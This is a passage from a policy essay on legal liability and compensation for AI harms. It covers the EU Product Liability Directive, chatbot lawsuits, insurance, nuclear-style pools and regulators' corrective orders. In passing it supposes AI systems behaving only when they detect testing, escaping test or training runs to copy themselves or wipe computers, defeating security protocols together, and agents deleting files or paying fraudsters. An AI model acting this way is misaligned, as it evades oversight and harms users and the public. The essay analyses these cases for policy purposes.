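Second, the court must sometimes presume that a product is defective unless the company proves otherwise. This happens if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

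Another presumption applies when a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This helps considerably in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

Business groups dislike these rules. DIHK, the German chamber of commerce and industry, argued that the Directive shifted the balance against companies without good reason, and that the German government's draft went further on proof than the Directive required. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, another business organisation, has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions. Consumer organisations take the opposing view, and BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation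 for harmful products* argues that people cannot check whether a product is safe before they buy it.

The presumptions matter more for AI than for a product like a toaster, which an engineer can take apart to show that it worked properly. A developer often cannot explain why its model produced a particular output, so whichever side has to prove how the model works internally is likely to lose. Putting that burden on developers is hard on them, but they chose to sell a product they could not fully explain, and the victim knows even less about it.

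### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance if researchers elsewhere knew how to find the defect.

A defect that takes many tests to find is still discoverable, even though developers may argue that no amount of testing reveals everything a model can do. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one task out of 1,000. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With 10,000 tasks, that chance falls below one in 20,000. The defence should fail here, because ordinary testing would have found the problem. It would be more likely to succeed if the model misbehaved only when it detected that it was not being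 tested, although researchers now know of that possibility too.

The period that the Directive considers also favours people harmed by models that run on the developer's servers. It includes what was known when the product went on sale or while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. If researchers publish a way to find the fault in March and the model hurts someone in June, the developer will struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable. Similarly, a company cannot avoid liability on the grounds that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from the company's own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

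Member states can remove the defence, within limits, so the same accident may have different results in different countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It removes the €500 threshold for property damage. Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear.

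It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, or data used for work. Because the word "exclusively" appears only in the rule on property, a laptop used for both work and personal purposes is covered, but a spreadsheet used for both apparently isn't. The largest gap is that losing money is not one of the listed kinds of damage, so the law doesn't cover someone whose only loss is financial, such as when an AI system gives them disastrous investment advice or sends their savings to a stranger.

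These rights also depend on national legislation. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the Directive into national law. Another twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. That brings the total to at least four of the 27. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill in parliament.

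A victim in a country that misses the deadline is worse off, because a directive binds governments, and people generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and a victim who still gets no compensation may have a claim against the state.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

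In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's output, as long as that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

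The proposal would have helped the hospital because it covered companies as well as individuals, and it applied to any loss that national law already compensated. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament about whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

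Kokalari's complaint about the number of rules is reasonable, but the AI Act does not do the same job as a liability law because it gives victims no compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the Product Liability Directive will already treat AI much like a phone charger. A new law would mainly extend liability to harm suffered by companies, financial losses, and harm that a model causes before anyone sells it.

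That last gap comes from the Directive's text. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which means using it commercially in the Union. If a model escapes from a test in California and wipes a Dutch family's computer, the family probably has no claim under the Directive. Partly for this reason, Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a related liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

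The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) and included centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see legal gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Some national politicians want their own governments to act without waiting for the EU. In the Netherlands, the motion *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (Dassen, 2026) asked the government to draw up a legal framework for who is liable when AI models cause economic and social damage.

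### "The AI did it" in California

The United States has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive, and liability is mostly a matter of state law. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Without this rule, a company might have argued that its agent, like the thief in the hotel, was an independent actor whose decision broke the chain of causation. The section bars this argument for everyone in the chain, including the bank and the security firm. It does not make any of them strictly liable. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was more to blame. A good lawyer will therefore argue that no reasonable company could have expected what the AI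 did, rather than that the AI acted on its own.

### What have the chatbot cases decided?

The leading American cases concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

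In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling gave claimants a way round the argument that software is not a product. But it was one trial judge's decision about whether a case could continue, and other courts do not have to follow it.

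In January 2026, before a jury had heard Garcia's claims, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not disclose. A settlement can compensate a family years earlier than a trial would, but it gives other developers no ruling on what a careful company should have done. It therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues warned about.

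The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They alleged that OpenAI was negligent, that ChatGPT was defectively designed, and that it had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The dispute shows how hard it can be to prove causation when the harm depends on a person's own state of mind. Even if ChatGPT gave inappropriate responses, the family has to persuade a court that a better chatbot would have prevented his death.

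Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Adams was not the user, so her estate's case also raises the question of what a developer owes to people its users might harm.

The families in these cases had transcripts of what the chatbot wrote and knew which company had made it, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have neither a record nor a known developer. According to Law360, the draft that a House Democrat published in October 2026 aims more broadly to help people harmed by emerging AI systems sue the developers. It remains a draft, so claimants still depend on state law.

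### A deleted photo album and an empty account

Suppose a retailer sells an AI agent under its own brand for €150. The agent runs on another company's model, and it tidies its owner's computer and pays her bills. She asks it to remove duplicate files and pay an electricity bill. It deletes her family photos and her small business's client records, then pays €9,000, all the money in her account, to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice. Recovering the photos costs €600 and rebuilding the records costs €2,000.

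In a country that has transposed the Directive, she can sue the retailer as the manufacturer, because the agent carries the retailer's name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this point for businesses that sell agents under their own brands. If the retailer had sold the agent under the developer's name, it would only have been a seller, and could usually have avoided liability by identifying the developer or its importer in time.

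She can also sue the model's developer if the fault was in the model. The developer may reply that the retailer removed a step where the agent asked before deleting anything. If the developer proves that the defect came from the retailer's design, the developer is not liable and the retailer pays.

Deleting original photos when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, so the court should presume a defect. Lost data is a typical result of such a defect, so the court should also presume that the defect caused the loss. If she had ignored a clear warning to make a backup, the court might reduce her compensation. A reduction of a quarter would leave her with €450 for the photos.

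| Loss | Product Liability Directive | Other claims in Europe | Claims in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to recover photos | yes | contract or negligence | contract; perhaps negligence or product liability |
| 2,000 to rebuild client records | no | contract; negligence in some countries | contract; perhaps negligence |
| 9,000 paid to the fraudster | no | contract; negligence in some countries; perhaps the bank | contract; rarely negligence |
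| 150 for the agent | no | contract | contract |

The Directive therefore covers €600 of the €11,750 total loss, or about a twentieth. It might have covered more if the agent had deleted the only copy of the password to her cryptocurrency savings. Compensation extends to all material losses that result from the destruction of private data, so she could argue that it included the savings. She can claim for the distress of losing irreplaceable photos only if her country's law compensates such distress.

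She needs another legal basis to recover the €9,000. The Directive does not affect her contractual rights, so she can claim that the retailer sold her an agent that did not work as promised. European banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but a bank may argue that she authorised this one by giving the agent her login details. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who do this would bear the losses themselves. The AI Liability Directive would have made a negligence claim easier for her to prove, but it would not have let her recover lost money in countries whose negligence law excludes such losses.

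In California, section 1714.46 would stop the retailer from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. She would still have to prove carelessness or a defect without the European presumptions, persuade the court that deleted data counts as damaged property, and overcome the courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. A contract claim avoids some of these problems, but the retailer's terms may limit its liability to the price of the agent.

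### Should the developer pay, or the user?

The case for making developers pay is that they can do the most to prevent harm. A developer that fixes a dangerous fault protects all its customers at once, and users cannot change a model's weights themselves. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider", and holding that party liable gives it a reason to act. The developer has also seen the test results and usually has more money than the user.

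A16z accepts that this argument has intuitive appeal but would presume that users are liable for what they prompt an AI system to produce. A claimant could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. Without the presumption, a16z argues, developers would protect themselves by refusing whole categories of harmless requests and would be less willing to publish open weights. It also argues that big companies could afford the lawsuits better than start-ups could.

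The firm has a financial interest in this because it invests in AI start-ups, which would pay less if users paid more. It answers that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products caused a public backlash. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but each start-up in its portfolio would still be worth more if it faced fewer lawsuits.

The presumption of user liability makes sense for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters. The fraudster intended the harm, and a developer could prevent it only by making the tool worse for everyone who writes honest letters. The presumption makes much less sense for the agent that deleted the photos. Its user asked for nothing unlawful and could not have corrected the model, and the presumption would not help her because she is also the victim.

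A16z also hopes that the presumption would let developers win many cases before the parties exchange evidence. This would save start-ups from expensive and hopeless lawsuits. But claimants often need the developer's documents to show the developer was at fault, and an early dismissal would prevent them from getting those documents. The Directive instead gives a claimant with a plausible case access to the evidence first.

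The companies that deploy AI systems stand between the developer and the user, and they are sometimes best placed to prevent harm. A bank, for example, decides which parts of its network an AI agent can reach and whether an employee must approve the agent's actions. The developer may know nothing about either decision. Making the developer pay for harm caused by the bank's reckless settings would be wasteful, as would making the bank pay for harm caused by a hidden fault in the model.

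Liability rules determine who bears the loss when two companies are at fault and one cannot pay. Suppose an AI system causes a person €1 million of harm, and a court finds a start-up 10 per cent responsible and a bankrupt company 90 per cent responsible. Under the Directive, the victim can collect the whole €1 million from the start-up, which is harsh on the start-up because it pays ten times its share. A16z wants each defendant to pay only its own share, so the start-up would pay €100,000 and the victim, who was not at fault, would go without the other €900,000.

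The Directive allows small software companies some protection. If a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can agree by contract that the manufacturer will not make the small company reimburse it for compensation. The victim can still sue either company despite this agreement.

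## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Holding every company at fault liable for the full amount helps a victim only if at least one of them has the money. After an accident that causes $100 billion in harm, perhaps none would have enough. Legislators have four main ways to find more money, which can be combined.

| Method | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Effect on the developer's care |
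|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | each developer, through premiums | a valid claim against the developer | stronger, if safer developers pay lower premiums |
| Industry pool | all developers, usually after an accident | damages beyond what the responsible developer or its insurer can pay | little direct change, but rivals gain a reason to watch it |
| No-fault fund | developers through a levy, or taxpayers | a harm of a listed kind, whether or not anyone was careless | weak, unless the levy rises with risk |
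| State backstop | taxpayers | losses above a set amount | weaker, unless the state charges for the protection |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require none of these, but the American nuclear industry has operated under a mixture of them for decades.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when power companies and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk unlimited claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of coverage. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

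Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $12 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors split the other $11.5 billion, which comes to about $121 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims might wait about five years for the last of the money.

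A $100 billion accident would exhaust the scheme. The two layers hold about $15.5 billion, and a surcharge of 5 per cent on the owners' contributions can raise this to $16.3 billion. The industry's liability stops there. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for the other $83.7 billion, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from. (The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of $15.35 billion before the surcharge, because it counts 94 reactors and leaves out one that no longer operates but still belongs to the pool.)

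The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance, so nobody has tested whether the reactor owners would pay their shares promptly.

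Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of contributions. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money that an ordinary lawsuit might not provide as quickly, or at all.

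The critics are right that the cap is a subsidy. But if the owner had only $10 billion, removing the cap would not help victims much, because they could never collect more than that from the owner. The Act gets them more by making other owners contribute.

The Act does less for safety. An owner whose single reactor causes a $15 billion accident pays the same contribution as owners whose reactors had no accident, at most about $166 million including the surcharge. It also loses the reactor, but without the Act it might have lost everything it had. The insurance is cheap too, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. The main pressure to run reactors safely therefore has to come from licences and inspections. A legislature that copied the payment scheme for AI without a comparable regulator would leave out that pressure.

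### Why Weil prefers insurers to auditors

Compulsory insurance can do more for safety if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion had too little at stake to justify spending $0.5 billion on precautions against a $100 billion accident. Suppose the law makes it buy $60 billion of cover, and insurers can see whether it has taken the precautions. The precautions cut the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which reduces the insurer's expected payout from $0.6 billion to $0.12 billion. If the premium falls by the same amount, the developer saves $0.48 billion, plus $0.08 billion in expected losses of its own, so the precautions now save it more than they cost.

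That much cover may be impossible to buy, though. Weil said in a 2024 interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), that policies tended to be limited to around $10 billion. With $10 billion of cover, the developer in the example would save only $0.16 billion, so it would skip the precautions.

Weil's more recent essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), argues that insurers would still check developers better than the independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, whom developers would choose and pay. He compares those verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it has to pay the claims if it is too lenient. It can hire the same experts a verifier would, and it can refuse to renew the policy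 until the developer fixes a problem.

Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest reports on a new technology because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. This pressure from buyers is much weaker when an AI system attacks a company that never bought it.

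Insurers can set a price without a long record of accidents. They covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history, and charged more where they were unsure. For AI, Weil expects yearly policies, with a new assessment whenever a developer starts a larger training run or publishes a model's weights. Yearly policies suit hosted models better than open-weight models, which may keep causing harm long after the developer's coverage ends.

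Weil also accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer with $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether a catastrophe costs $100 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the largest dangers.

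He is less convincing when he claims that the government could run this system without judging which models are safe. In the 2024 interview, he suggested that a regulator would decide how much cover each developer needs by estimating the worst harm its model could cause. That takes much of the expertise he thinks governments lack. If the regulator estimates $5 billion for a model that could do $100 billion of harm, the insurer will have little reason to look for the larger danger.

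### Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies

Some insurers already sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced protection against financial losses from AI in May 2025, according to a news report cited in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026).

Ordinary business policies in the United States are moving in the opposite direction. According to the law firm Fenwick, in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced an exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that, according to one lawyer, more insurers were filing with state regulators to use this and two related exclusions.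 Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers go further, with absolute exclusions that apply whenever the use or development of AI is involved.

If the security firm that adapted the model has a policy with an absolute exclusion for AI, its insurer can refuse to pay, and the hospital whose records the AI system shut down can collect only from the firm's own assets. A policy that doesn't mention AI may be little better. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. Some insurers in Britain, however, are expressly writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

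Few companies seem to have filled the gap. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to insurers, as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the matter, but filings with state regulators suggest she is right about the direction of the market.

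American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson scheme pays for those. No similar scheme covers the harm that AI exclusions leave uninsured. A law requiring insurance would also have to limit exclusions, or a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy that leaves out the main danger.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a pool in which the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. In the version that best preserves the responsible developer's incentives, the others pay only after that developer has run out of money.

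Suppose the developer with $10 billion has four rivals with $20 billion each. After a $100 billion accident, victims could collect $90 billion instead of $10 billion. The developer would have no more to lose, so it would still save only $0.08 billion by taking the precautions. But its rivals would together save $0.64 billion, which is more than the precautions cost, so they would have good reason to demand the precautions or even pay for them.

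Friedman hopes developers would respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing safety tools. He suggests an exemption from competition law to make this easier. The exemption would need tight limits, because companies that can object to a rival's launch on safety grounds may use that power to protect their own sales.

The pool could also bankrupt the whole industry, as the accident would bankrupt all five companies in this example. Price-Anderson avoids that by capping each owner's contribution, but this leaves more of the loss with victims or taxpayers. Risk is also hard to measure. Friedman mentions computing power, parameter count and AI revenue. A developer can't reduce any of these by testing its models more carefully, so a formula based on them would mostly charge companies for being large.

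This kind of pool also pays only after a court holds a developer liable. Victims get none of the rivals' money if they can't prove carelessness or can't find out whose model hurt them.

### No-fault funds and state backstops

A no-fault fund avoids much of that problem. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such funds as a way to compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people injured by vaccines, including people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. Tran explains that this also let manufacturers supply vaccines without first facing the prospect of lawsuits worldwide.

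For AI, a fund would be most useful when a very large loss consists of many small ones. If an AI-assisted attack costs a million people $500 each, the total is $500 million, but few of them would find it worthwhile to sue. The fund could pay them even if nobody identified the model. Its rules would still have to define which losses count as AI losses, and Tran expects disputes about that. For instance, when a criminal uses a chatbot to improve a fraudulent email, it is unclear whether the victim has suffered an AI loss or an ordinary fraud.

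A compensation fund does little for safety if careful developers pay the same levy as careless ones. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the fund recover its payments from a developer that turns out to have been careless.

A government backstop can cover losses that private money cannot. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government helps pay for extreme losses from terrorist attacks, with total payouts capped at $100 billion a year. Weil suggests a similar backstop for AI and notes that Congress could choose a different limit. Even $100 billion would cover only a small part of the losses from an extreme catastrophe. By one estimate he cites, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

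The obvious objection is that developers would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. Tran finds this more troubling for AI than for vaccines, because private companies develop AI largely for commercial gain and its public benefit is less clear. This is a strong objection to free protection. But a government would probably help the victims of a catastrophe anyway, so developers may already have an unwritten guarantee. A written guarantee would at least let the state charge for it in advance and require safety measures in return.

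### Charging for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay $1 trillion after a disaster. In his example of the deceptive drug trial, a $2 billion expected loss leads to damages of $20 million for each of 100 victims.

That calculation treated all the victims alike. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a more general formula for one victim's share:

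*S* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

Here *N* is the expected loss from disasters too large to compensate, *c* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C* is the total ordinary compensation the developer should expect to owe. The variable *e* measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and *E* is the average of *e* across all the injuries.

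Suppose the same AI system also injures another 100 people by miscalculating their doses, and everyone in both groups suffered $100,000 of harm. Each victim then accounts for 1/200 of the total compensation, and an equal share of the $2 billion would be $10 million. Reducing deception by 10 per cent would reduce the risk of disaster by 10 per cent, so *e* is 1 for the people it deceived. Reducing miscalculations by 10 per cent would reduce the risk by 2.5 per cent, so *e* is 0.25 for the others, and the average is 0.625. Multiplying $10 million by each victim's *e* and dividing by the average gives each deceived patient $16 million in punitive damages and each of the others $4 million, which again adds up to $2 billion.

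The formula is meant to stop developers from preventing only small accidents. If the developer prevented half the injuries without making a disaster less likely, it would still owe $2 billion in punitive damages. But if it prevented all of them, nobody could sue and it would owe nothing. Weil acknowledges in a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) that his scheme could encourage companies to eliminate the warning signs of a catastrophe without doing much to prevent it.

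The US Constitution is a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process. At nine times, the 200 victims would receive $180 million in total, less than a tenth of what the formula requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include all the possible victims of a disaster that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the Constitution. Legislators might do better to make developers pay the state a fee for creating the risk.

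Juries would also struggle to estimate the risk. The developer's expert might put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.02 per cent and the victims' expert at 2 per cent, so the award could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $20 billion. In the Filan interview, Weil replied that juries need only be right on average, since developers respond to the award they expect. This works only if the developer can pay the high awards. If a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion, the average is $8 billion, but a developer with $10 billion expects to pay only $5.5 billion.

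His other reply, in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, is that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the size of that risk. That is true, but some policies work with a much rougher estimate. An official deciding whether to require $0.5 billion of precautions needs to know only whether they prevent more than $0.5 billion of expected harm, while a jury has to name a figure.

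### When the victims live in another country

If a model escapes in California and damages computers in fifty countries, victims may not know which court to use or whose law applies. Other dangerous industries have dealt with this through treaties.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear reactor liable without proof of fault, and normally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Countries that have also joined a supplementary convention signed in Brussels add public money to what the operator pays. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a French operator must cover €700 million, public funds raise the total to €1.2 billion, and the member states jointly add €300 million. The resulting €1.5 billion is about a tenth of what the American scheme provides. Countries can require more from operators. Germany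 sets no limit on what an operator owes, but requires proof of funds only up to €2.5 billion.

Making one company liable for all harm would suit a frontier model that its developer runs on its own servers. It would work much less well for a model that several companies have modified, and Tran warns that small firms further down the chain could not bear that burden. Copies of an AI model may also run in many countries at once, whereas a reactor accident happens in one place. Even the nuclear treaties took decades to link. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a country in the Paris system did not automatically give victims in a Vienna country a claim, and China still belongs to neither system.

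The oil pollution conventions of 1992 offer a better way to raise money. A tanker's owner is liable for a spill without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must carry insurance. If that doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays more, using contributions from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea, so buyers of oil help to pay for spills. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from companies that buy large amounts of AI computing. The conventions are a weaker model for deciding claims, because oil on a beach is easy to recognise and investigators can usually find the ship it came from.

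Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless and a private company owned it. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed.

A similar treaty on AI would help the Dutch family from the previous section, whose computer was wiped by an escaped Californian model. The Netherlands could claim compensation from the United States, so the family would not need to sue a foreign developer. But the few countries that build frontier models would have to agree to pay for damage in all the others. Tran doubts that the United States and China could agree on such terms while they are competing over the technology.

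## What can a court or regulator order a developer to do?

The Dutch family might be compensated for their computer under a treaty, but the model that wiped it could do the same to another family the next day. Preventing that takes a corrective order. The mildest orders require a company to hand over documents, and the most severe require it to destroy a model. Authorities have used every kind in between on companies that build or use AI.

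| Order | Legal basis | What the authority needs | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | EU data protection law | a question relevant to its duties | Italy asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected (2025) |
| Repair | EU data protection law | a breach of the law | Italy told OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's privacy notices (2023) |
| Restrict a feature | US consumer protection law | an unfair or deceptive practice | Rite Aid's five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance (2023) |
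| Add a monitor | US consumer protection law | usually a settlement | outside assessor for Rite Aid's data security (2023) |
| Suspend | EU data protection law | an apparent breach that cannot wait | Italy stopped OpenAI using Italians' data (2023) |
| Withdraw or recall | US vehicle safety law | a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | about 363,000 Teslas with self-driving software (2023) |
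| Delete a model | US consumer protection law | a model built with wrongly obtained data | Everalbum's facial recognition models (2021) |

This ranking is rough. Deleting an old model that nobody uses costs a company less than suspending its main product for a week. A software recall can also be fairly easy for a company to carry out. The American road safety regulator asked Tesla for a recall because Tesla's software could let cars roll through stop signs. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but agreed to the recall, which consisted of a free update over the internet. A developer can similarly replace a faulty model on its own servers.

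### The European Commission's powers

The Commission's strongest powers over general-purpose models come at the end of a sequence that starts with a request to the developer for documents. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the request must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the next step, in which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluates the model itself. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

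If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets it "request" three kinds of measure where they are necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the duty of most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the Union;
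- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

"Request" sounds voluntary, but a developer that ignores one risks the fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Article sets a specific condition for measures that reduce a risk but none for withdrawal. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a new safeguard. EU courts are unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law generally requires authorities to choose the least restrictive measure that works. In practice, the Commission would need a strong case for withdrawal, including why a smaller change would not be enough.

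The Commission may also settle with the developer. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If it finds that a model helps beginners break into hospital networks, for example, the developer might offer to reserve the hacking features for vetted security firms and pay for a new test every three months. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Settling is faster than a contested case, and the developer probably knows better than the Commission which fix will work. But the developer has an incentive to offer as little as it can, and a weak commitment that ends the Commission's scrutiny is worse than an open investigation.

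The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so older cases under other laws are a better guide to what orders achieve.

### Emergency orders under California's AB 1

SB 53 does not give California the power to switch off a dangerous model, but AB 1 would. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited several cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols, sometimes by working together, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

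The bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary. Newsweek reports that an order could suspend a model's training, use or release.

The power over training matters because a withdrawal order would have no effect on a model that is not yet on the market. If an agent escaped from a training run and started copying itself to rented servers, the Office could order the developer the same day to pause the run, cut the agent's network access and hand over its logs.

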